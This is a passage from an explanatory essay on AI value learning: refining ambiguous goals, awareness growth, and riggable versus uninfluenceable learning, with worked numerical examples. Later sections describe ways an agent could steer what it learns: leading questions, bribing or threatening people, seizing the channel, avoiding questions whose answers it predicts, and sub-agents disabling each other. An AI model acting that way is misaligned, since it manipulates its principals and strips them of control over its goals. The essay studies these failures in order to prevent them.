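| Freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people checked whether the revisions changed the rules' meaning, and most saw no substantial change in these versions. Judging by the first rule, they may have been too generous. The original required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revision only requires that it not "promote or condone" torture. A cake recipe clearly satisfies the revision, but arguably not the original. Much of the original disagreement may have been about whether responses on unrelated subjects complied, and the revision removed that disagreement by replacing a duty to act with a prohibition. The rules on privacy and freedom of thought changed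 in a similar way.

He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended. The revision "Fill the tanks with light water" would produce almost no disagreement, but it would be wrong for a reactor operator. The experiments show that clearer wording and shared methods of interpretation can make AI judgments more uniform, which helps when several agents must follow the same rule. They also show where a rule is ambiguous, so its author can decide what it should mean. An agent that revised the rule itself could settle a question of value while appearing only to clarify the wording.

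### Goals that include their reasons

An agent can more easily repair an instruction if it knows what the instruction was for. *On Goal-Models*, an essay on an online forum, proposes representing an agent's goal as a model of how the world should be, much as its beliefs form a model of how the world is. A utility function covers every possible state but usually depends on fairly simple features, whereas a goal-model can describe in detail how the parts of a desired state fit together but may not provide useful information about most states. For example, an architect may have a clear idea of a great cathedral without being able to score every other possible cathedral.

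A commenter on the essay compared the two to a computer program and a table of its outputs. The table gives the same answers as the program for the inputs it includes, but it does not show how the program computed them. The commenter argued that knowing this logic helps when something important to a person's values turns out not to exist, because the person can see how the remaining parts were meant to work together and restore them.

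In the water example, a table of points for full and empty tanks would not help the agent decide how to value heavy water, but a goal-model that included the tank's purpose of supplying a greenhouse would rule heavy water out. Similarly, a good model of honor might include the reason people valued a reputation for keeping promises, which was that it let them trust one another. An agent could then preserve that trust even after the old concept of honor had broken down.

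The essay calls the idea "fairly inchoate" and gives no procedure for making repairs. A goal-model can also have several reasonable repairs. For example, people may have valued honor both for the trust it created and for the status it gave them, and the model would not necessarily show which mattered more. An agent also can't easily use a goal-model to choose between a 60% chance of one cathedral and a 90% chance of another, a choice that utility functions handle well. The most useful part of the proposal is that an agent should store the reasons for a goal along with the goal itself, which it can do even if it also uses a utility function.

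### Realism and anti-realism

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, chimpanzees may deserve the protection given to persons even if everybody denies it. Realism fits the way people think about hard moral questions, since they usually worry about getting the answer wrong. It also gives a simple account of moral progress. People who defended slavery were wrong about who mattered, and were not just using the word "person" differently.

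Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this kind. Many think the answer to a moral question depends on people's attitudes or decisions. They can easily explain why two careful people might agree on every scientific fact about chimpanzees and still disagree about how to treat the animals. Realists reply that people can disagree for a long time about questions that do have answers. Anti-realists can still criticize defenders of slavery for ignoring facts and violating principles they accepted elsewhere.

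Someone can be a realist about some categories and not others. They might accept Hendry's view that "hydrogen" always included deuterium but think that only a decision could make a chimpanzee count as a person. Massimi rejects LaPorte's argument about heavy water but finds his argument about biological species more successful, because biologists have competing systems for classifying them.

A realist agent might become so confident in its own moral conclusions that it overrules its principal. An anti-realist agent might stop investigating too soon and treat a question as a free choice when further facts or arguments would have changed the principal's mind.

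Armstrong points out that realists and anti-realists agree on more than it might seem. Realists hope to discover a complete moral system and anti-realists hope to construct one, but neither has a system that a programmer could put into a machine. In practice, both start with incomplete moral rules and extend them to new cases, and both can reject an extension that rests on a factual mistake or counts statues as happy people.

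Realists and anti-realists can therefore support the same policy for an agent. The agent should use facts, purposes and the principal's other commitments to narrow the options, leave important remaining choices to the principal, and record them as decisions that the principal can revisit. The principal might need to revisit a decision because it turns out to be wrong, as a realist would say, or because the principal comes to want something else, as an anti-realist would say.

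## Keeping a refined goal stable as concepts grow

When a principal chooses light water over heavy, the choice covers only the distinctions drawn so far. Oxygen has heavier isotopes too, and some water molecules contain one atom of protium and one of deuterium. An agent that keeps learning will keep meeting differences like these, and any of them could make its goal ambiguous again. It needs a method for extending the goal, one it can still accept after its concepts have changed.

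### The value of a whole and its parts

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a version of decision theory that suits this problem, because it attaches probabilities and utilities to the same things, namely propositions. "The tank holds water" is a proposition, and so is "the tank holds heavy water", which describes one way for the first to be true. If B₁ and B₂ exclude each other and are the only two ways for A to be true, Jeffrey's rule is

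U(A) = P(B₁ given A) × U(A and B₁) + P(B₂ given A) × U(A and B₂)

The value of a coarse proposition is therefore the average of the values of its finer parts, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a tank of light water is worth 8, a tank of heavy water is worth 2, and nine tanks in ten hold light water. A tank of water is then worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4.

Armstrong's refactoring equation would have given both kinds of tank the same value. Jeffrey's rule lets their values differ, as de Blanc's critic wanted, as long as the probability-weighted average equals the original value. Because of that weighting, the rule barely constrains the value of a very rare part.

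The value of the whole also depends on the probabilities. If the plant changes supplier and half the tanks now hold heavy water, a tank of water is worth 5 instead of 7.4. The agent still values each kind of water as before, so its goal has not drifted. To keep the figure at 7.4, it would have to overvalue one of the two kinds. The values of the parts should stay the same unless the agent learns something that bears on them. The agent also needs probabilities for parts it has only just heard of, and philosophers disagree about how it should get them.

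### Keeping the old proportions

In *awareness growth*, an agent starts to consider possibilities it had not thought of before, whereas ordinary learning changes the probabilities of possibilities it already had in mind. Awareness can grow by *refinement*, which divides an old possibility into finer ones, or by *expansion*, which adds a possibility incompatible with all the old ones.

The philosopher Richard Bradley proposed a conservative rule for both. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, explains it with Bradley's example of tomorrow's weather. Someone gives "cold and cloudy" a probability of 0.2 and then realizes that the day could be humid or dry. "Cold and cloudy" should keep its 0.2, which the person now divides between humid and dry. Suppose instead that the person thinks cold rain is four times as likely as cold snow, and then realizes that it might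 be misty. Rain and snow may both have to give up some probability to mist, but rain should remain four times as likely as snow. In symbols, if P is the old probability and P⁺ the new one,

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø named this rule *reverse Bayesianism*. Bradley applies the same idea to values, advising people to "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences". An agent that preferred light water to heavy water would keep that preference after learning about a third kind.

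The rule fails when the new possibility is relevant to the old comparison. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* describes someone going to a cinema that is showing a French or German film, which could be a thriller or a comedy. The person then realizes that the film's language could be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is simple-minded and probably chose a film with easy language, which the person associates with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before. It isn't irrational for the person to change the relative probabilities of thriller and comedy in this way. Similarly, hearing of special relativity changed physicists' views on whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion.

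Mahtani's objection is more fundamental because it uses two stories that have the same structure but call for different answers. In the first, a guest in a flat hears someone singing in the shower. The singer seems equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant the guest knows about. Then the guest realizes that there may be another tenant. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" used to be equally probable, so if every ratio between probabilities has to stay the same, the other tenant gets a probability of zero. The natural fix is to keep Bob and the landlord equally probable and let "a tenant is singing" become more probable than either.

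In the second story, someone is about to see a fair coin tossed and believes that tails always shows a lion. They then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The repair that worked for the singer would make tails more likely than heads. The probability of heads should stay at 0.5, and some of the lion's probability should move to Stonehenge.

Either case could arise with a tank that holds brine or water. Suppose an agent knows only about light water, gives brine and water a probability of 0.5 each, and then learns about heavy water. If a worker fills half the tanks with brine, the probability of brine should stay at 0.5, as it did for heads. If the worker picks at random from a store with one drum each of brine, light water and heavy water, the probability of brine should fall to one third. To choose between these, the agent has to know how the tanks get filled, which it can't learn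 from a rule about ratios.

Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* adds a case in which the agent knows nothing useful. You give equal probabilities to your friend Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. Then you learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of one quarter, as you would have if you had known about all four from the start. This raises the probability that Jan is a liberal from one third to one half. The danger for a goal is that an agent which weights kinds of water equally could give one kind more weight just by subdividing it.

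Defenders of the rule can say that these stories combine two events, a growth in awareness that preserves the ratios and then some ordinary learning that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens at the second step for the person to learn from. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes a different pair of stages, in which the agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to them. Roussos thinks Mahtani's cases show that the first stage needs its own theory. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that standard Bayesian theory needs no amendment, because awareness growth is an increased ability to tell possibilities apart. Schipper points out that even where reverse Bayesianism applies, it does not determine the probability of the new possibility, and that it relies heavily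 on beliefs the agent formed when it knew less.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general conservative rule exists. They still use the fixed ratio to describe cases where the new possibility favors neither of the old ones. The fixed ratio is therefore a sensible default for an agent. An agent that discovers the tanks come in two colors should keep the same estimate of how many hold heavy water, unless the supplier uses color to mark the contents.

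### What the agent expects to think later

An agent can still hold itself to something weaker. A *reflection principle* requires its present valuation to equal the valuation it expects to hold after learning or reflection. Steele and Stefánsson's version for beliefs, Awareness Reflection, covers an agent that expects to become aware of something but cannot yet say what. If P₁⁺, P₂⁺ and so on are the probabilities it might hold afterwards, then

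P(A) = sum over i of P(the agent will come to hold Pᵢ⁺) × Pᵢ⁺(A)

For example, someone planning a trip to the beach gives sun a probability of 0.4, clouds 0.4, and 0.2 to some kind of weather they haven't thought of. They expect that once they identify it, they will be equally likely to assign 0.6 to sun and 0.2 to clouds or the reverse. The average for sun is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, so Awareness Reflection holds. But this person is certain to end up thinking either sun or clouds three times as likely as the other, which violates reverse Bayesianism. Awareness Reflection allows large changes of mind as long as the agent can't predict their direction.

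The argument for it is that an agent that violates it will accept bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that it will later give "the tank holds light water" a probability of 0.6. On the assumption that it will, its present probability for light water is nevertheless 0.8. A bookmaker sells it three bets at prices it considers fair:

- For 0.4, a bet that pays 1 if the agent comes to the later view and the tank holds light water.
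- For 0.4, a bet that pays 0.8 if the agent does not come to the later view.
- For 0.1, a bet that pays 0.2 if it does.

The agent has paid 0.9. If it does not adopt the later view, it collects 0.8 and loses 0.1. If it does, it collects 0.2 from the third bet and sells the first back to the bookmaker for 0.6, which it now thinks is a fair price. These also add up to 0.8, so it still loses 0.1.

Steele and Stefánsson defend a similar principle for preferences. If you predict that you will prefer staying at home once you know what the unidentified weather is, and nothing else about you will change, you should not prefer the beach now. Otherwise you would be willing to pay to stop your better-informed self from staying at home. The principle covers only changes that come from greater awareness, so paying to restrict your later choices is sometimes reasonable when you expect to know less later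 or to have become a different sort of person. For example, a tired parent might have a vasectomy while the sleepless nights are still a vivid memory.

That restriction matters for a goal. Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic ends as given, and exclude experiences that transform the agent or interfere with its thinking. So under this principle, an agent that expects further training to change what it wants has no reason to adopt the new wants in advance. The principle also doesn't cover discoveries the agent didn't foresee, and it assumes the agent isn't steering its own learning. Pettigrew is more skeptical about how much anyone can prove here, because six arguments all support the usual rule for new evidence but support three different norms for awareness growth, ranging from no constraint to implausibly strict ones.

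### Refining before acting

So far the agent has waited for new distinctions to turn up. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that under certain conditions it should look for them.

They use Jeffrey's framework, in which an act is also a proposition. When the agent notices that an act A, such as "fill the tank", can be done in two ways it had not considered, B₁ and B₂, it replaces A on its list of acts with "A and B₁" and "A and B₂". Dividing an act into k variants takes k − 1 of these two-way splits. A completely new act can enter the list in the same way, split off from "something I haven't thought of".

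Before it looks, the agent doesn't know which variants it will find or how it will value them. It can still have beliefs about the result. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values it will give the variants, and let q be the probability it will give to B₁ if it simply does A. London and Mohseni assume two main things about these beliefs:

- *Reflection*: the present value of A equals the expected average of its variants, U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂].
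- *Uncertainty*: the agent thinks there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.

Each variant must also have a probability above zero. The theorem then says that if A is the agent's best act at present,

E[value of the best act after refinement] > U₀(A)

The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and is greater if the numbers differ and both have nonzero weight. By the second assumption they may differ, so the expected maximum is greater than the expected average. By the first assumption, the expected average is what the agent already thought A was worth.

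Suppose the agent values filling the tank at 5. It then notices that the plant has two valves, one for light water, worth 8, and one for heavy water, worth 2. Before it noticed the difference, it was equally likely to open either. The average is still 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, so the value it assigns to filling the tank hasn't changed. But it can now choose the light valve and get 8, a gain of 3. If it would have opened the light valve nine times in ten anyway, filling the tank was already worth 7.4, and choosing adds only 0.6.

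This gain comes from discovering that what the agent had treated as one act is actually two, whereas asking the principal was valuable because it helped the agent choose between acts it already distinguished.

London and Mohseni also consider a person choosing between two acts, each better for one of two values that the person cannot weigh against each other, such as honesty and compassion. Splitting an act may reveal a variant that beats the alternative on both values, so the person need not decide how to trade them off. They prove that this happens with positive probability, but they assume that the agent's uncertainty already includes such variants. The theorem is useful mainly as a reminder to look for a third option before declaring that a choice between incommensurable values has no answer.

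### When to stop

Refinement takes effort, and an agent could go on dividing its acts forever. Suppose the effort of each split subtracts c from the agent's payoff, and each split's expected gain is smaller than the one before, tending toward zero. London and Mohseni show that the agent should then keep refining as long as the next expected gain is at least c. If the gains are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, and c is 1, the agent should make two splits, for a net gain of (3 − 1) + (1.5 − 1) = 2.5. If c is more than 3, it should act on its coarse goal without refining it.

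The rule depends on the gains getting smaller, but some distinctions are worth drawing only in combination. Telling light water from heavy may be worth 0.5 to an agent that doesn't know where its tanks are going. Also telling greenhouses from reactors may add 5, because the agent can then send each the right kind of water. If drawing each distinction uses resources worth 1, an agent that looks only at the next gain never draws the first, and misses a net gain of 3.5. The agent also has to estimate the value of distinctions it hasn't yet drawn, with little to go on except how useful earlier ones were.

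### How the gain can disappear

The gain of 3 requires the agent to control which variant occurs. If the supplier decides what comes out of the pipe, filling the tank is still worth 5, even if the agent distinguishes light water from heavy. London and Mohseni allow for this by noting that an agent may distinguish states of the world more finely than it can act. Partial control gives part of the gain. If the valve marked "light" delivers light water 80% of the time, opening it is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8.

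An agent with no control can still benefit from finding out what is in the pipe before it acts. Suppose its next-best act, such as repairing a pump, is worth 4. It fills the tank if the water is light and repairs the pump if the water is heavy, for an expected value of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. This benefit is the ordinary value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good analyzed in 1967.

A more serious problem is that the agent's estimates may be wrong. Suppose both variants are worth 5, but the agent overestimates one by 3 and underestimates the other by 3. It estimates their values as 8 and 2, picks the 8, and gets 5. The estimates still average 5, so they satisfy the reflection condition, which requires the agent's estimates to be right on average before it looks. To get what it expects, the agent needs the variants it scores at 8 to be worth 8 on average, which is a stronger condition.

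Comparing more variants makes the illusion worse. Suppose every variant is worth 5 and each estimate is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low, independently of the others.

| Variants compared | Expected highest estimate | Real value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.25 | 5 |
| 10 | 7.99 | 5 |

The apparent gains shrink steadily, as the stopping rule requires. If examining each additional variant subtracts 0.5 from the net value, the agent examines three, expects a net value of 6.25 and gets 4. An agent that knew how noisy its estimates were would correct them all back to 5 and see no reason to refine. The theorem holds for an agent that makes this correction, but an agent that refines using its uncorrected estimates tends to favor the variants it overestimates most.

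London and Mohseni's theorem also concerns an agent's own values. They model someone who specifies more precisely what they are already committed to, so the person's considered judgment of the variants is the standard. When an agent works for a principal, its considered judgment is only an estimate of someone else's. Suppose the principal values one kind of water at 8 and the other at 2, and the agent picks the right one with probability r. Its choice is worth

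r × 8 + (1 − r) × 2 = 2 + 6r

which is more than 5 only if r is above one half. An agent that refines "water" by its own lights and is right 40% of the time gets 4.4, so it would have done better to choose a valve at random.

The theorem is still useful here if the agent and principal divide the work. The agent can look for the distinctions, since it may know far more about water than the principal does, and the principal can say what each variant is worth. The cost c then includes the principal's time.

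### Could a rule keep labeling new cases forever?

*Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that a rule would be suspiciously powerful if an agent could learn it and then safely extend the principal's concepts without most of these consultations. The essay responds to a research problem from the Alignment Research Center, in which an AI system predicts the results of plans for guarding a diamond in a vault and people want to know whether the diamond is really still there.

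People can answer this question for a set of easy cases, such as plans that use only one of the vault's machines. From those answers, a method has to learn a rule that says yes or no in other cases. The essay imagines a method with two guarantees:

- *Safety*: the rule never says yes when the true answer is no, though it may say no when the true answer is yes.
- *Generalization*: the rule says yes to at least one case outside the set it learned from.

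The first guarantee means the new yes must be correct. The method can therefore add that case to its examples, learn a second rule from the larger set, and label a case yes whenever either rule gives a yes. Neither rule ever gives a wrong yes, so the combination doesn't either. The second guarantee then ensures another new case, and the process can stop only when nothing remains to be labeled. If the method can always find a predictive model with the information it needs, a fixed set of easy answers would be enough to label every case.

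According to the essay, this is hard to believe, because some of those cases would lead people to revise their concepts to suit their purposes. For example, the organizers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local license. The organizers had several reasonable ways to classify this pilot and chose according to what they wanted the distinction for. A rule that got such cases right would need information about people's purposes, but its examples contained only factual answers about easy cases. The essay concludes that no method that learns from a limited set of easy cases can have both guarantees, though it acknowledges that it has no formal proof.

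Readers found problems with repeating the process. One imagined a rule for deciding whether an essay is about astrology that improves each round only by ignoring one more blank space at the end of the text. The rule would keep labeling new cases forever without learning anything about astrology. The reply accepted that the second guarantee should cover a certain share of the remaining cases, not just one. Others objected to the assumption of perfect safety. If each round has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of having none after 5,000 rounds is about 0.7%, and later rules learn from those wrong labels.

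Several readers said that repetition cannot create information, so the rule reached in the thousandth round must already follow from the original examples and the method's assumptions. The reply was that the rounds might be steps in one long calculation, so the question is how much information the examples contain. One reader suggested that confidence should fall as the rule gets further from the original examples, and that the paradox arises only because the method treats its own guesses as equally good. This suggestion was endorsed in the reply, and it resembles Armstrong's advice to compare each new model with the training environment instead of with the previous refactoring.

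Another reader gave a version of the argument without the repetition. If two concepts agree on every easy case but disagree about some case x, a safe rule cannot accept x, because the examples don't show which concept is right. The reply was that this would also rule out ordinary learning, since some strange concept always fits the same pictures of cats and dogs. This objection is fair if every conceivable concept counts, but much weaker if only natural candidate refinements count. As in KWIK learning, a rule trained on tap water can then safely add rain and river water, which every natural candidate accepts, but not heavy water, on which the candidates disagree.

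The rule can then label a case "ambiguous" permanently. A diamond taken apart molecule by molecule and put back together may or may not be the same diamond. That question can stay open, because a planner can choose a plan that leaves the diamond intact. The water agent can likewise fill a greenhouse's tanks from the tap without settling whether heavy water counts as water. The second guarantee fails at that point, so the chain of new labels ends and no paradox arises.

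The essay argues that a rule must contain a lot of information about people's values to identify where to stop. Nobody would mind a plan that turned a diamond into its mirror image, atom by atom. But if a robot surgeon's plan did the same to a pet dog, the dog would look healthy and then starve, because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. The change in geometry is the same in both cases, and someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing wrong with either plan.

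A rule could classify both cases as ambiguous, which would be safe, though the agent would give up a few good plans for making diamonds. But the agent would have to recognize that mirror-imaging an object differs from moving or rotating it in a way that might matter. Leaving such cases permanently ambiguous therefore answers the logical argument better than the practical one, because it helps only an agent that can already tell light water from heavy water.

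### Agents that disagree with themselves

An agent may also settle on more than one refinement, with a different part pursuing each. In the exchange about water, Bensinger granted that such an agent could be stable in principle. One sub-agent might make heavy water on Mondays and Tuesdays while another makes light water for the rest of the week. But each would get more of what it wants by disabling the other, so in many scenarios one of them ends up in control. Otherwise, they will tend to agree to merge into a single agent with a compromise goal, because both lose by undoing each other's work.

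An example with invented numbers shows why the sub-agents have reason to make a deal. Suppose the plant can fill or empty 10 tanks a day. If the sub-agents leave each other alone, they produce 20 tanks of heavy water and 50 of light water each week. If each spends half its time emptying the other's tanks, the heavy-water sub-agent ends the week with none and the light-water sub-agent with 15, so both would prefer a truce.

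The truce may not last. Suppose the light-water sub-agent has a 90% chance of winning a struggle for the plant, and the damage would leave the winner with 60 tanks a week. It expects 0.9 × 60 = 54 tanks from fighting, which is more than the 50 it gets under the truce. The heavy-water sub-agent expects only 6. A new deal with 60 tanks of light water and 10 of heavy is better for both than a fight. The shares in this deal depend on who would probably win a fight, which has no connection with what the principal meant by "water".

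Refinement can improve the deal. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange and can think only of dividing it or fighting over it. When they look more closely, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything they care about. Two sub-agents might similarly find that one cares about the greenhouse and the other about the reactor, and send each the water that suits it. London and Mohseni prove a general version for Nash bargaining, in which two parties choose the option with the largest product of their gains, and find that the benefit is larger when the parties' preferences differ more.

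But their proof assumes that neither side ever loses when more options become available, which is not always true under Nash's rule. Suppose the best deal gives each side 0.75, and a new option would give one side 1 and the other 0.7. The rule selects the new option because 1 × 0.7 is greater than 0.75 × 0.75, and the second side is worse off. A sub-agent that foresaw this might try to prevent the agent from learning the new distinction.

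Whether a merged agent would keep making 90% heavy water and 10% light depends on what produces the split. An agent that adds 0.9 for each tank of heavy water and 0.1 for each tank of light would make only heavy water, if both took the same resources to make. An agent would prefer to make both only if each additional tank of the same kind were worth less than the one before, as under the weighted logarithms that gave this split earlier. That agent prefers 90 to 10 over 95 to 5 or 85 to 15, so it would have no reason to change the split on reflection. If the split is only a truce, it will last only until the balance of power behind it changes.

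If the split expresses doubt about what the principal meant, it should be temporary. An agent that gives heavy water a probability of 0.9 and is about to ask satisfies the reflection principle, since its expected future probability is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, even though the answer is certain to change that probability to 1 or 0. But if merging has turned those probabilities into fixed weights, the agent will keep filling one tank in ten with light water even after the principal says "heavy".

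## Keeping the agent from steering what it learns

An agent that changes its goal when the principal answers a question may have a reason to influence the answer. If one reading of "water" is easier to satisfy than the other, the agent can score better by getting the principal to choose the easier one.

### What steering is worth

Suppose the water agent's score depends on the *declared* meaning, so that whatever the principal says becomes the goal. An honest question gives it an expected score of 8.8, as before. But if the agent can word the question so that the principal always says "light", it makes all light water and scores 10 every time.

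The principal still meant heavy water in one case out of five. Scored by what the principal really meant, the steered answer is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6

The agent could have achieved this without asking, because an answer that is always "light" carries no information. The agent's score rose by 1.2, and the principal lost the 1.2 that an honest answer would have added.

The agent would steer even if steering used resources worth 1 under either reading, because it would still score 9, which is more than 8.8. But making all light water without asking would have been better by 1, whichever water the principal meant.

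Which way the agent steers depends on how the two columns are scaled. If every entry in the heavy column is ten times as large, a "heavy" answer lets the agent score 40, so it steers toward heavy water even though the principal probably meant light. On average, an honest answer would then be worth 16 to the principal, and the steered one 4.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways an agent could steer what it learns. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, ask leading questions, or pick hypothetical cases that make people generalize in a direction that suits it. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answer.

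### Cake or death

The idea goes back to a forum post, *Cake, or death!*, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent gives equal probability to two goals, one that values cakes and one that values deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer, without penalty, which goal is right.

In the naive version of the problem, the agent judges its future acts by its present mixture of goals. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 under that mixture. If it asks, it will either bake a cake, worth 0.5, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1, so it doesn't ask. A water agent with this fault wouldn't ask either. Under its present mixture, all light water is worth 7.6 and all heavy water is worth −3.2, so asking appears to be worth only 0.8 × 7.6 + 0.2 × (−3.2) = 5.44.

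The remedy is to judge each outcome by the goal the agent will have learned by then. Asking about cake is then worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and the agent asks. But a more sophisticated version of the problem arises if the agent works out beforehand that the programmer would say "cake". Asking is now worth only 1, because the agent would bake one cake. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at one half each and three deaths are still worth 1.5. The agent therefore doesn't ask, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer, even if it already knows what the answer would be.

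The post proposes that no action should change the expected probability that a goal is right:

E[P(goal is right) after action a] = P(goal is right)

This applies the reflection principle to goals, so an agent that knows the programmer would say "cake" should value cake already.

Even this condition is too weak. In another of Armstrong's examples, the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and it will find out which is the easy one before it acts. It expects to make three of the easy one, for an expected score of 1.5. Then a reliable source offers to tell it whether the right goal is the easy one or the hard one. If the agent expects to hear "the hard one", it expects to score 1, so it has an incentive not to listen. The condition still holds, because hearing this leaves cake and death equally probable. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact,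 such as "cake is easy", as well as on average.

Readers of an earlier post on this problem, *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, objected that a rational agent has no reason to avoid bad news, since not hearing it doesn't change the facts. The reply compared the agent to a child who thinks taking a cookie becomes wrong only when their mother says so. The child knows she would say no, so they take the cookie without asking. An ordinary reasoner treats the mother's answer as evidence about whether taking the cookie was already wrong, but a program that updates its goals treats answers this way only if someone designs it to.

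The agent may also control who is there to answer. In *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, 100 people would say "cake" and one would say "death". The agent chooses whom to ask, and before asking, it also creates the next 1,000 people and decides which answer they will favor.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turns these examples into a general theory. An agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each. These actions and observations form a *history* h. A *learning process* ρ is any rule that gives the probability of each candidate reward R after each complete history, written P(R given h, ρ). This definition is deliberately broad enough to include an agent that writes down its own reward and then obeys it.

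After a history, the agent's learned goal is the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by these probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point onward, the expected learned goal is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and *riggable* otherwise.

The stronger property concerns where the goal comes from. An environment μ determines what the agent will observe after any series of actions. The process is *uninfluenceable* if some fixed rule η assigns probabilities to the rewards in each environment so that

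P(R given h, ρ) = sum over environments of P(R given μ, η) × P(μ given h)

In words, the agent learns which environment it is in, and the environment determines the goal.

The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward is 10 and the doctor's is 1. The type of learning process depends on what the child believes about the parents.

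| The child's belief | Type of process | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable | None, since both would give the same answer |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | May change the answer, but not the odds |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Decides the career |

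Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Whatever the agent does, its expected future probability for an environment equals its present one, and η attaches the same rewards to that environment regardless of the agent's actions. Averaging over histories therefore gives, for any policy π,

sum over histories of P(h given π) × P(R given h, ρ) = sum over environments of P(μ) × P(R given μ, η)

The right-hand side does not contain π, so no policy can change the expected goal.

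The converse fails in the second row of the table. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", banking becomes certain while this environment is still possible, so η would have to assign this environment the banker's reward. If the child asks the father, the same reasoning requires the doctor's reward, and no fixed rule can assign both.

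But Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same learned goal after every history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The construction starts with the average goal before any question and adds, for each question the agent could ask, the change that the environment's answer would produce. If B and D are the two rewards, the child starts at ½B + ½D. Each parent who would say "banker" adds ½B − ½D, and each who would say "doctor" subtracts it. The new rule therefore assigns 1.5B − 0.5D to the environment where both would say "banker", and ½B + ½D to those where they disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother cannot tell whether the father agrees, so the learned goal is the average of the two cases, which is B. The contribution of the question the child didn't ask averages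 to zero, as it always does if the process is unriggable.

The cancellation is fragile. As *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains, the child might find the mother's diary and learn that she favors banking. Her answer is then certain while the father's is still open, so the process becomes riggable. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the child would have learned both answers from the diary, and the choice of parent still wouldn't matter.

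An unriggable process can also go badly wrong without any new information. In another of the paper's examples, a coin decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Whether or not it does, the chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is 50%, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning. Armstrong's condition from 2015 rules this out, because if the coin lands heads, the swap changes the probability of a reward for white from 1 to 0.

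### Choosing an action that is worse under every goal

Riggable learning can lead an agent to make choices that no candidate goal supports. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both rewards.

| Action | Value if banking is right | Value if medicine is right | Score under the learned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
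| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under either goal, but the child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. The water agent made the same kind of choice when it spent resources on steering.

An agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse than another under every goal. All its policies lead to the same expected mixture of goals, so a policy that is certain to be better under every goal is also better under the mixture. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabeling of its rewards would make the best policy one that is certain to be worse in this way. A riggable agent may therefore behave well only because its present goals happen to give it no reason to steer what it learns.

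The researchers tested the parent example in a small grid world, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a penalty of 0.1 per move. They treated the mother's answer as correct. The standard agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it reached first. The counterfactual agent adopted the answer the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent's behavior | Its own score | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
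|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes moves on a question whose answer it can predict, and in the second it avoids a question because it can predict the answer. These results illustrate the theory but are weak evidence of how often trained systems steer what they learn, because the agents were tiny and the definition of the correct answer favored the counterfactual agent.

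### Comparing the remedies

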